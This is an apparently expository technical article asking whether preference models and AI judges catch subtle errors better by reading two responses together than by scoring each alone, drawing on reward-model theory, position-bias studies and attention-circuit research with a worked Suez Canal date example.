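# Does reading two responses together help a preference model detect subtle differences?

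## Scoring responses separately and reading them together

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two responses to the same prompt a person would prefer. Chatbot developers use preference models because training produces far more responses than people could read. In independent scoring, also called pointwise scoring, the model scores each response without receiving any other. In joint reading, the model receives two or more responses in one input, so its processing of one can depend on the others. Several research groups have argued that joint reading makes a model better at catching small faults, such as a single wrong date in an otherwise sound answer. Intuition about people is weak evidence about neural networks, so the fact that most people would check two similar documents side by side gives this argument little support.

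### What a preference model is for

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the best-known use of preference models in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, which is the usual name for a preference model that outputs scores. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model towards answers that score well. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two further uses, picking the best of several sampled answers and filtering machine-written training data. In all of these uses, an error that the preference model cannot detect is not penalised.

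Preference models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x and two responses to it, one of which a judge (often a human annotator) has marked as better. The winner is usually written y_w and the loser y_l. A pair records which response was preferred but not why. If an annotator chose an answer because its date was right, the data doesn't show that the date mattered, and the model can learn any feature that tends to separate winners from losers. For this reason, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's social chatbots, filter their pairs by differences in length and emoji count.

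Most current preference models for text are transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Layer by layer, it rebuilds each token's vector using material from other tokens, and the operation that does this is attention. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, reduce it to a weighted sum:

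new vector for token i = Σ_j α_ij · (vector for token j)

Here α_ij is the share that token j contributes to token i, and the shares for each i add up to one. The network computes them by comparing the tokens' vectors. In the textbook's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector for "it" draws most heavily on "chicken" and "road", the two things it might refer to. Most large language models run left to right, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Information can therefore pass between two responses only if they are in the same input. Even in a left-to-right model, the second response can then draw on the first.

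### One response, one number

A scalar reward model, r(x, y), takes a prompt x and one response y and outputs a single number for the response's quality. Developers usually build one by attaching a small linear layer to a pretrained language model, which converts the vector at the last token into a score. They use the last token because, in a left-to-right model, only its vector can depend on the entire response.

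Preference pairs contain choices and no scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring a to b is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) - r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Developers then look for the parameters that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. That amounts to minimising the average, over all the pairs, of the Bradley-Terry loss:

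-log σ(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))

The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the winner leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when the winner trails by 2.

The model scores each response separately, although both appear in the formula. Lambert's sample code runs the network on the prompt with the winning response, runs it again on the prompt with the losing response, and subtracts one output from the other. The responses are therefore compared outside the network, after each has been reduced to a single number. Training on pairs shapes the network's weights, so the model learns what tends to distinguish better responses from worse ones in general. But when it scores a particular response, the other response isn't part of its input. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-BLENDER*, made the same criticism of earlier ranking systems, some of which used losses that contrast candidates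 in training but still scored each candidate alone.

### Two responses, one verdict

A joint pairwise model reads a prompt x and two responses, a and b, together. It outputs either which response is better or the probability that a is better, P(a beats b | x, a, b).

In its classifier form, the network takes the prompt and both responses as one sequence and outputs a number s(x, a, b), where σ(s) is the probability that a wins. The loss is -log σ(s) when a is the better response and -log(1 - σ(s)) when b is. Nie and colleagues trained a scalar model and a joint classifier, both starting from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B. Meta uses the scalar model to guide reinforcement learning and both models to compute win rates when evaluating a new chatbot. Using both in evaluation makes it harder for a chatbot to score well merely by exploiting the flaws of one. PairRM, a small ranker from the LLM-Blender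 project, is another joint model that outputs numbers and no text.

The other form is the generative judge, a language model that gives its verdict as text, often after written reasoning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known prompt for one. With this prompt, the judge is given a user's question and two labelled answers, and is instructed to write a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie.

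A generative judge can also read responses separately. Zheng and colleagues also defined single-answer grading, in which the judge scores one answer by itself. Among the generative models that Liu and colleagues survey, Generative Verifiers scores one solution at a time and PairJudge RM compares two. An experiment that compares a generative judge reading both answers with a scalar model reading one changes both the type of model and the number of answers it reads.

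The training loss does not mark the boundary either. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, place all the candidate responses in one input and take a score from the last token of each. With two candidates, their loss is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss. Their model outputs scalar scores and is still a joint reader, because the later responses can draw on the earlier ones. (The first response in the sequence has nothing but the prompt before it, so its score is in effect an independent one.)

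A model that reads two responses together may change its verdict when their order is swapped. This cannot happen with a scalar model, because it scores each response separately. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. The remedy, called an order swap, is to run the comparison twice with the responses in opposite positions and combine or check the verdicts. In the conservative version, a response wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and any disagreement counts as a tie.

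Later judges still need this. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, reversed the order of the responses in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the strongest judges in the study, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where all the answers came from one capable model.

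An order swap doubles the computation needed for judging. *JudgeLM* (2023) objects to it for that reason and because it leaves the underlying bias in place. It proposes swapping positions in the training data instead, so that position stops predicting the winner. Even without order swaps, comparing every pair among G responses takes G(G-1)/2 evaluations, which *Think Before You Score* (2026) gives as a reason for using independent scores in reinforcement learning. Ten responses need 45 comparisons, or 90 with order swaps, while a scalar model needs only ten runs.

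### One pair, three models

Suppose a user asks for a short history of the Suez Canal, and a system produces two 200-word answers that are identical except for the year the canal opened. Answer a gives 1869, and answer b gives 1896. The canal opened in 1869, so answer a is better. This is a near-identical pair, meaning two responses that share almost all their text and differ in one or a few places that decide which is better.

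| Model | What it receives | What it outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar reward model, first run | The question and the answer with 1869 | A number |
| Scalar reward model, second run | The question and the answer with 1896 | A number |
| Joint classifier | The question and both answers | The probability that the first answer is better |
| Generative judge | Instructions, the question and both answers | Text that ends in a verdict |

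When the scalar model scores the second answer, nothing in its input marks the date as needing more scrutiny than the other 199 words. To rank the pair correctly, it must detect from what it learned in training that 1896 does not fit the Suez Canal, and that one error must lower the score for the whole answer. The joint models can use the same mismatch, but their input also includes the other answer's version of the sentence. When a left-to-right model reaches "1896" in the second answer, its attention can draw on "1869" from the otherwise identical sentence in the first.

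### The claim and its two halves

Jiang and colleagues presented joint encoding as a way to "distinguish subtle differences between candidate outputs", an early version of a claim that has often been repeated. They argued that individual scores may miss nuances when the candidates all come from capable models, and pointed to short responses that differ by only a few words but vary considerably in helpfulness or harm. In the same year, Zheng and colleagues wrote that single-answer grading "may be unable to discern subtle differences between specific pairs". Yang and colleagues argued in 2026 that independent scoring lacks the ability to contrast candidates implicitly.

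These claims describe the architecture correctly, since a scalar model takes only one response as input. The idea that reading both responses together improves detection is a hypothesis, and both of the 2023 papers qualify it with "may".

A difference between two responses can also be subtle in two ways. The responses can be close in quality but differ in nearly every sentence, as can happen with those Jiang and colleagues collected from eleven language models. Or the texts can be almost the same while one is clearly better to anyone who knows the date, as with the Suez answers. A method could do well on one kind of pair and badly on the other.

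Even for the Suez pair, "detecting the difference" covers two abilities, which are locating where the responses differ and adjudicating which version is right. A file-comparison program finds every difference but cannot adjudicate. A scalar reward model that firmly associates the canal with 1869 may rank the pair correctly without locating the difference.

Reading two responses together clearly helps a model find where they differ. It is less clear that it helps the model decide which is right. If the responses give different dates, for example, the second adds no evidence for either date. Zheng and colleagues tested this kind of judgement in a small experiment. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and counted a failure whenever it called an incorrect answer correct. It failed 14 times out of 20. One of the problems it misjudged was elementary, and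 GPT-4 solved it when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference answer cut them to 3. GPT-4 had both responses in every case, but it lacked a reliable way to tell which was right. Twenty judgements by a 2023 model are limited evidence, and current models are far stronger at mathematics, but finding a difference is still a separate task from deciding which response is right.

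How hard it is to tell which answer is right also depends on the rest of the text. If both Suez answers add that digging began in 1859 and took ten years, the answer with 1896 contradicts itself, and a model could catch the mistake from that answer alone. Without those details, the model has to know the correct date. Logical errors can therefore leave evidence within a single response that isolated factual errors often do not, and the value of a second response may differ between the two kinds of error.

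### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical argument can show what information a second response could add for an ideal judge, or for one with limited knowledge, but not that any trained network uses that information. Studies of attention examine the mechanism more directly. They can show whether tokens in one response attend to the matching tokens in the other, though a network may detect a difference and still make the wrong judgment. Research on document ranking has compared separate and joint encoding for years and at large scale, but the texts it uses seldom differ by a single word.

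The most direct way to compare the two kinds of model is to train both from the same starting weights on the same pairs, as Yang and colleagues did with two base models. If the model that reads both responses together scores higher, the data and the base model cannot be the reason. But most test sets consist of ordinary pairs, which differ in length, tone and content at once, so a higher average score on them doesn't show whether the model would detect a single wrong year.

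Researchers can address that gap by inserting one mistake into a good response and checking whether the evaluator prefers the original. They then know where the difference is and which version is right, and can test separately whether the evaluator identifies each. However, inserted mistakes may be easier to detect or stranger than the ones language models make unprompted. Benchmarks of near-identical answers apply the same idea at larger scale. Having the evaluator select among sampled solutions tests practical value, because the errors are natural and the aim is a correct answer. But the result depends on the number of comparisons and how they are combined, as well as the quality of each comparison.

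Agreement with human preferences, the usual measure of preference models, is a poor test of whether they detect subtle differences. Feng and colleagues warn that annotators can overlook small errors in long answers, and when they gave people their own consistency test, about a third of the verdicts on complex tasks were inconsistent. If the annotator who labelled the Suez pair never noticed the date, the label is random, and a model that judges the date correctly will agree with it half the time.

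## What a second response can add in principle

### When separate scores are enough

Let q(x, y) denote the true quality of response y to prompt x. This notation assumes that quality depends only on the prompt and the response, which is plainly right for factual accuracy. The Suez answer that gives 1869 is equally accurate whether the answer next to it gives 1896, 1869 or no date.

Under this assumption, a scalar scorer that outputs q(x, y) ranks every pair correctly, so no joint pairwise model can do better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that a reward model only has to preserve the true ranking, so any strictly increasing transformation of q works too. If joint reading improves the verdicts, the independent scorer must have failed to reproduce q's ranking because it lacked knowledge, computation or suitable training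 data.

The assumption is less safe when the target is human preference. According to Sun and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a fixed utility, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. The bias can depend on the annotator, the prompt and the response, but not on the other response. An annotator who rates a plain answer lower because it appears beside a vivid one breaks this rule. Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) also break it, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no scalar score can represent them.

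A scorer with limited knowledge can only estimate the quality q(x, a) from what it has read, and the best estimate can depend on the other response, b, even when quality does not. In symbols, E[q(x, a) | x, a] and E[q(x, a) | x, a, b] may differ. An ideal judge does at least as well with b as without it, because it can ignore b. A trained network may not ignore b, so reading both responses together can make its judgments less accurate in practice.

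### Scoring a near-identical pair

When two responses are nearly identical, scoring them separately can often still reveal a small difference in quality despite the noise in the scores, and a short calculation shows why.

Suppose response a is better than response b by Δ, and the scorer's output for each is its true quality plus an error, e_a or e_b. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. (A scalar reward model returns the same score every time, so "noise" here means variation from one pair to another.) The scorer ranks the pair correctly when Δ + e_a - e_b is above zero. The variance of e_a - e_b is σ² + σ² - 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 - ρ), which gives

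accuracy = Φ(Δ / (σ√(2(1 - ρ))))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The correlation term comes from Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which modelled how people compare things such as handwriting specimens. He observed that a judge in a generous mood overrates both specimens, so the errors are positively correlated. He also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which one good specimen makes the other look worse. For most practical work he set the correlation to zero.

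For near-identical responses, ρ = 0 is a poor assumption. If a scorer overrates the prose of one Suez answer, it overrates the same prose in the other, and subtracting the scores removes the error. If the real difference is Δ = 0.3 and the typical error on a single response is σ = 1, more than three times as large, accuracy is about 58% at ρ = 0, 75% at ρ = 0.9 and 98% at ρ = 0.99. A scorer that reads each response separately could therefore be excellent at ranking near-identical answers even if it is mediocre at ranking unrelated ones.

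The formula assumes the score changes by the full Δ when 1869 becomes 1896. Real scores may change by less, or in the wrong direction. The table replaces Δ with the average change in the scorer's output and keeps σ at 1.

| Average change in score in favour of the better response | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 (the full difference) | 58% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.03 (barely reacts) | 51% | 53% | 58% |
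| -0.3 (reacts the wrong way) | 42% | 25% | 2% |

Shared text makes a scorer's ranking more consistent, whether or not the ranking is correct. If a scorer rates the wrong date higher on average, it will do so almost every time when the effects of everything else cancel.

There is some evidence that reward models respond to the wrong things. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that, on four reasoning benchmarks, removing the question from the input changed the rewards comparatively little. Changing the numbers in the question had a much larger effect, especially on the maths problems of GSM8K. It concludes that these models depend heavily on consistency between specific values. Such a model could catch the wrong year in a Suez answer that contradicts itself, but not in one where nothing else bears on the date.

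### Checking the place where the responses differ

Joint reading could direct computation to the words that decide the comparison. Suppose each Suez answer makes 20 checkable claims and a judge has time to check five, always correctly. A judge that scores the answers separately and picks claims at random checks the date in the 1896 answer a quarter of the time. Otherwise the scores tie and it has to guess, so its accuracy is 25% plus half of 75%, or 62.5%. A judge that reads both answers can skip the 19 claims they share, check the date and be right every time.

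The benefit of reading both answers together shrinks as the judge makes more checks. With 20 checks per answer, a judge that reads each answer separately is also right every time. Transformers don't check claims one by one, but they process each token through a fixed number of layers, and a generative judge can do only a limited amount of reasoning.

If the judge doesn't know when the canal opened, reading the responses together still draws its attention to the date, but it can't tell which response is right. Joint and separate judges are then both at 50% accuracy, but the joint judge may not appear to be guessing. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score pairs of responses separately and also compare them directly. The average gap between the two responses' scores was only 0.19 and 0.36 points, respectively, on a 10-point scale. When forced to compare, the same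 models still picked winners, and on many questions with almost no gap in score, the winner changed between repeated runs.

The extra differences a model detects may also not matter. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) studied models that judge speech recordings. Adding silence to a clip barely changed the scores one judge, UniSRM, gave when rating clips independently. But when it compared clips directly, its preference for the padded clip fell to 0.069 with a second of silence at each end. Other judges showed mixed effects or many ties.

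### Doing without an absolute scale

An independent judge has to turn quality into a number without knowing what number the other response will get. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) blame this for what they call calibration collapse, in which models that score their own solutions separately give high marks to plausible but wrong ones. They argue in part that absolute scores have no globally comparable scale, because preference data identify the utilities in models such as Bradley-Terry only up to a monotonic transformation.

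The same function scores both answers to a prompt, and a monotonic transformation of its scores leaves their order unchanged, so the choice of scale cannot explain why a scorer misranks them. The scale is a problem for a single pair only if it shifts between the two runs or is too coarse to register the difference.

Coarseness is a problem for generative judges that score in whole numbers. Such a judge might detect that 1896 is wrong and still give both Suez answers 8 out of 10. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five evaluators on 403 matched pairs in which one response used a user's history appropriately and the other did not. Separate scores from 1 to 5 put the right response ahead in 63.0% of pairs, while joint comparison, averaged over both orders, reached 89.0%. But 35.9% of the pairs had tied scores, so separate scoring favored the wrong response in only about 1%. Breaking the ties by coin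 flip would bring separate scoring to about 81%. More than two thirds of the apparent gain from joint comparison therefore comes from counting every tie as a failure.

The remaining 8 points still need explaining, and joint comparison does seem to help when separate scores tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs both separately and jointly. In 3,662 of them, GPT-5 gave the two responses identical separate scores from 0 to 100, although the reference labels favoured one. Comparing them jointly, it picked the favoured response in 78.5% of these pairs. GPT-5 evidently had relevant information that was missing from its separate scores, but the result doesn't show whether a finer scale or a closer look at the differences brought it out.

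A weak baseline can make the benefit of joint comparison look larger than it is. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) fitted Thurstone's model to a judge's verdicts and estimated that joint comparison had 4.5 times less noise than absolute scoring. But the absolute scores were almost unrelated to expert judgements (R² = 0.003). At the smallest quality gap, joint comparison was right 55.1% of the time, not much better than chance.

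People also seem to find comparing easier than scoring. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each. When workers compared the areas of two circles directly, they erred 6% of the time, against 18% when the researchers derived the order from separate estimates. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% and 46%. These results contradict part of the sufficiency argument, which predicts that comparing should not help because anyone with scores can put them in order afterwards. Shah and colleagues concluded that people do not compare by first scoring each item. The gain was much smaller when workers judged which paragraph had more spelling mistakes (40% against 46%), a task closer to finding errors in text, perhaps because counting mistakes depends mostly on noticing them and not on the sense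 of scale needed to estimate a distance in miles.

The evidence is mixed on whether a second response helps language models use a rating scale. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like responses sound in 47 languages, found that judges did better when they read two responses together, even with detailed grading rubrics that should have made separate scoring sufficient. The gains reached 18% in preference accuracy. Worked examples, which should help independent judges use the scale, closed little of that gap. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) instead found that independent scoring beat pairwise prompting when models rated texts for social-science research, and that five worked examples improved independent scoring substantially. The study also averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, which produces fractional scores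 and so avoids most ties.

A scalar reward model r(x, y) already outputs fractions, so it should benefit little from the finer scale that a second response may give a judge that outputs whole numbers. If neither model has learned the date, neither benefits, because there is no difference in estimated quality for a finer scale to express.

### Using the other response as evidence

The most interesting question is whether seeing the other answer could help the judge decide which date is right when its own knowledge is not enough.

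Comparing the two answers in the bare Suez pair shows the judge that at least one is wrong, but doesn't help it identify the correct date. Suppose the system that wrote the answers gives the correct year 60% of the time and any particular wrong year 10% of the time, independently for each answer. The chance of getting one answer with 1869 and one with 1896 is then proportional to 0.6 × 0.1 whichever of the two dates is correct, so the dates are equally likely.

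If a third answer also gives 1869, the comparison is between 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6, so the odds are six to one in favour of 1869. This is majority voting, which Singh and colleagues describe as the simplest way to combine sampled solutions. It works only for tasks with objective answers, and it depends on the errors being independent. If the system has learned the wrong year, it will repeat that year, and the majority will be wrong.

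Two answers can be enough if they are less alike. Suppose the answer with 1869 mentions that Empress Eugénie of France attended the opening. A judge that doesn't know when the canal opened can still reject 1896 if it knows that France had no empress after 1870. It could not have found the error by reading the 1896 answer alone, however closely, because the premise it lacked is in the other answer.

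The detail about the empress could also be made up. A judge that accepts evidence from responses can accept false evidence too, as GPT-4 did when wrong answers misled it on a problem it could solve alone. A judge that can place the canal's opening even roughly around 1870 doesn't need that detail, because it can score 1869 above 1896 in separate runs.

### Pairwise losses and pairwise inputs

When researchers call a reward model "pairwise", they may mean its loss or its input. A pairwise loss compares the model's outputs for two responses during training. With a pairwise input, the model reads both responses together. The standard scalar reward model, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, has a pairwise loss but reads each response separately.

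*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves when a pairwise loss helps. It compares two ways to fit a function f(x, a) of a prompt x and a response a, using data with numerical rewards and several responses per prompt. Value regression fits f(x, a) to each observed reward. Value difference regression fits the difference in f between two responses to the same prompt to the difference in their rewards. Both minimise squared error.

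Their main assumption is that the average reward has the form f*(x, a) + b*(x). The learner's class of functions contains f*, but b* can be any function of the prompt. For example, b* could represent graders who mark every answer to history questions harshly. This offset doesn't affect which response is better, but value regression still has to fit it. It cancels when you subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, much as errors on shared text cancel in a near-identical pair.

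When the function class is finite, the error bound for value regression includes a term, which no amount of data removes, for the part of the reward that the class cannot represent. The bound for value difference regression has no such term. Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which difference regression learns to choose the best response with probability approaching one as the number of prompts grows, while value regression keeps choosing badly.

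For linear functions, neither method is always better. Differencing removes the bias caused by the offset, but it also discards the absolute level of the rewards, which can raise the variance of the estimate. In simulations with no offset, value regression did better at every non-zero setting tested. When informative comparisons were rare, difference regression overtook it only as the offset grew.

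They then trained linear scorers on the internal vectors that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced for 1,000 prompts, using scores from three existing reward models as the observed rewards. With 64 or more labelled responses per training prompt, difference regression chose better responses for all three. With 512 responses per prompt, it reduced regret (the reward lost by not choosing the best response) by between 9.7% and 24.0%.

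These proofs don't settle whether a model should read two responses together, because f reads only one response under both methods. If anything, they support independent scoring, since a scalar model can get the benefit of comparison they identify from its loss alone. The results also don't apply directly to standard reward models, which learn from recorded choices. Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley-Terry loss to future work. In experiments, a joint classifier may beat a scalar model trained on absolute ratings because of its loss rather than because it reads both responses.

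### What separate encodings can compute

An independent scorer condenses each response before anything compares them. Results from communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, show that a tiny difference can still be recovered afterward.

Two people each hold a string of m bits. They cannot talk to each other, and each sends one short message to a referee, who has to decide whether the strings are equal. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) gives a method that needs only two bits from each person. Both people use the same random string. Each counts the positions where the random string and their own string both have a 1, and reports whether the count is odd or even. They repeat this with a second random string. Two different strings produce identical reports 25% of the time, even if they differ in only one bit. With 20 random strings, the chance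 falls to about one in a million. Without shared random bits, the two people need messages of about √m bits, according to *Adjacency Sketches in Adversarial Environments* (2023).

Separate messages can even locate a single difference. The positions are numbered in binary, and each person adds up the numbers of the positions where their string has a 1, without carrying. If the strings differ in exactly one position, adding the two totals in the same way gives the number of that position. Each total needs only twenty bits for strings a million bits long. This is the principle of the Hamming code, which *Adjacency Sketches* uses to recognise strings that are one bit apart. The task gets much harder when the strings differ in many places. For strings of m bits, even estimating the number of differences to within about √m takes a number of bits proportional to m.

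Separate encoding can preserve a tiny difference between two strings if someone designs the code for that purpose, but preference training doesn't design a reward model's encoding that way. A referee who finds the bit where the strings differ still doesn't know which string is correct.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proves that vectors computed separately for k responses can reproduce any table of pairwise preference scores in which swapping two responses reverses the sign, if each vector has 2k numbers. Scalar models are therefore limited in which preferences they can express because they output a single number, not because they read each response separately. But the theorem only shows that suitable vectors exist, and their length grows with the number of responses.

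The best-known negative results concern search engines that use a bi-encoder, a model that turns two texts into vectors separately and compares only the vectors. *Autoregressive Ranking* (Rozonoyer, You and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a model needs vectors with at least ln(k!) / (2 ln k) dimensions to produce every possible ordering of k documents, which is at least 428 dimensions for 1,000 documents. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit on which sets of documents a search can return. Both limits arise because the model uses the same vector for a document whatever the query. They do not apply to a scalar reward model, which reads the prompt and response together and computes a new score for each prompt.

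Separate encoding can also be an advantage. The difference r(x, a) - r(x, b) is the inner product of two short vectors, (r(x, a), 1) and (1, -r(x, b)). For targets that are sums of a few such products, *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) shows that the size of separate encoders depends on the dimension of each input, not on their combined dimension. If quality is a property of each response alone, independent scoring has a built-in structure that a joint model would have to learn.

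The theoretical result closest to near-identical pairs is about images. Models such as CLIP, which encode images and captions separately, often fail to distinguish "a red car and a blue dog" from "a blue car and a red dog". Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proves that separate encodings can in principle make this distinction, and traces the failure partly to training. If swapped captions are rare in the training data, a model that ignores which colour belongs to which object has almost the lowest possible loss. NegCLIP, which was fine-tuned on such swaps, came closest of the 18 models Lo measured to its theoretical ceiling for separating swapped captions.

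A model that treats the two responses in a near-identical preference pair as equal has a loss of 0.69 on that pair. If one training pair in a thousand is near-identical, learning to judge all such pairs perfectly would lower the average loss by at most 0.0007. This limit applies to both joint classifiers and scalar models, so reading both responses together does not by itself provide much training signal for learning which small differences matter.

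## How attention between responses can locate a difference

A model that reads both Suez answers in one input can find the mismatched dates only if its attention links the right places in the two texts. Each transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token, and a token draws most heavily on the tokens whose keys best match its query. Training shapes the queries and keys, so different heads come to link different tokens.

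### Finding the matching place

Suppose the answer with 1869 comes first, and treat each year as a single token. Most words in the second answer have an exact copy in the first, and attention heads that link copies are well documented. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found "duplicate token heads" in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that attend from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence and pass on the position of that occurrence. Researchers now routinely screen for such heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) assigns a head to a type when its attention to the positions expected for that type is at least 30 times the baseline.

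"1896" has no copy in the first answer, so a head would have to find "1869" by its meaning or its surroundings. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) reports matching by meaning in a cross-encoder, a model that reads two texts, here a search query and a document, in one input and scores them together. In 13 of its heads, tokens attend strongly to their own copies and mildly to words with similar meanings. Replacing these heads' outputs with average values lowered the mean score for documents containing an extra query term from 5.1 to -4.4, so the model depends on them. A head like this could link 1896 to 1869, but it might just as easily link 1896 to another year in the first answer.

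The surrounding words are a better guide to the matching place in the other response. GPT-2 small also has heads that add information about the preceding token to each token's vector. An induction head uses that information to attend from a word to the token that followed the same word earlier. From the "in" before the date in the second answer, it could attend to the "1869" that followed "in" in the first. But "in" probably occurs many times in 200 words. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) reports a more selective version in a small transformer, where two previous-token heads in series let later layers use the two tokens before each position. More such heads allow longer matches, and a match on "canal opened in" would pick out a single place. According to the same paper, the induction heads that researchers have found in real language models match only one token.

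### Carrying the mismatch to the verdict

Once "1896" has attended to "1869", its vector contains information from both years. The feed-forward network in each layer, which transforms each token's vector separately, could then detect that the years differ. This step is the least documented part of the account. The heads described so far detect agreement, but almost everything agrees in a near-identical pair, so the model has to find the exception.

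The closest observation again comes from document search. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues studied three cross-encoders in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026). In the smallest, MiniLM, some heads attend more strongly between query and document when the document is irrelevant, without favouring identical tokens. They interpret these heads as detectors of non-relevance. They also found that overlapping vocabulary can make matching heads less reliable. In the largest model, the two heads that best separated relevant passages from unrelated ones no longer stood out when the irrelevant passages shared many words with the query.

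The later steps are better supported, at least for search. In the model Lu and colleagues analyzed, the matching heads pass match information to the query's tokens, and four heads in a late layer carry it to the token whose vector produces the score. Vast and colleagues likewise found that this token picks up relevance information only in the last few layers. *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) found that, in a language model asked to judge relevance, several heads carry the interaction between query and document, while two others have by far the largest effect at the last token, where the answer appears.

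*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traces the computation in five open language models acting as judges. A shared set of components in the middle and late layers forms the judgement, and separate late components turn it into a rating or a yes-or-no label. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections in a corrupted run recovered nearly all of the judgement signal. Some of the tasks involve comparing two sentences, but none involves choosing between two responses.

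A more direct test is to block attention between the responses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, did this on RewardBench, a test set in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. On its reasoning problems, where chance is 50%, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 65.3% to 55.9% accuracy when the second response could no longer attend to the first, and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat fell from 59.3% to 51.4%. So these judges use attention between responses, although some of the drop may come from running them in a way they were never trained for. The experiment also doesn't show what information this attention carried, and the tokens of the verdict could still attend to both responses.

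### How PairRM reads a pair

PairRM is designed around attention between the two responses. Jiang and colleagues join the prompt and both responses into one sequence, with a marker token before each part, and take the last layer's vectors at the three markers. A small network uses the prompt's vector and response a's vector to compute a score s_a, then does the same for response b to get s_b. The difference s_a - s_b is the model's confidence that a is better. Each score depends on both responses, so s_a can change when b does.

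The training loss is binary cross-entropy on each score. If a is the better candidate, the loss is

-log σ(s_a) - log(1 - σ(s_b))

which pushes s_a up and s_b down. (The formula printed in the paper would push both scores up, presumably a slip.) In the original version, the labels came from automatic metrics that compare a candidate with a reference answer. The network produced one score per metric and averaged them. The released model, which LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)* describes, learned from six datasets of human preferences. It has 0.4 billion parameters, starts from a pretrained model called DeBERTa-v3-large, and accepts at most 2,048 tokens.

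Jiang and colleagues shuffle the order of the candidates during training so that the model learns to give consistent verdicts, but this doesn't guarantee consistency. In their worked example, one candidate beats another by 1.69 in one order and by 0.12 in the other. By default, they therefore run every pair in both orders and add up the confidences.

### Two-way and one-way attention

DeBERTa's attention is bidirectional, so every token can draw on every other token, before or after it. PairRM's readout depends on this because each marker comes before the text it summarises. Bidirectional attention also lets "1869" and "1896" draw on each other. In the search models, Vast and colleagues found that matching heads work in both directions, with nearly proportional strength.

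In a causal decoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the second answer can attend to the first but not the reverse. Of the two years, only the one that appears second can have a representation that reflects the mismatch. This is "1896" if the 1869 answer comes first, and "1869" if the order is swapped. If later layers had learned to treat that mismatch as a sign of error, the model would penalize whichever answer came second. To judge correctly, it must combine the information about the mismatch with knowledge of which year fits.

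A decoder can still compare the answers after reading both, because the position where it produces the verdict can attend to either one. A generative judge can also write the two dates next to each other in its reasoning. But the first answer's vectors were computed without the second, so they don't indicate that the dates differ.

### Where position bias comes from

This asymmetry can contribute to position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Wang and colleagues point out that only the one-way attention mask and the position encoding make a standard transformer sensitive to the order of the responses. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) adds that models give disproportionate attention to the first few tokens of any input, regardless of their meaning, while common position encodings favour recent tokens.

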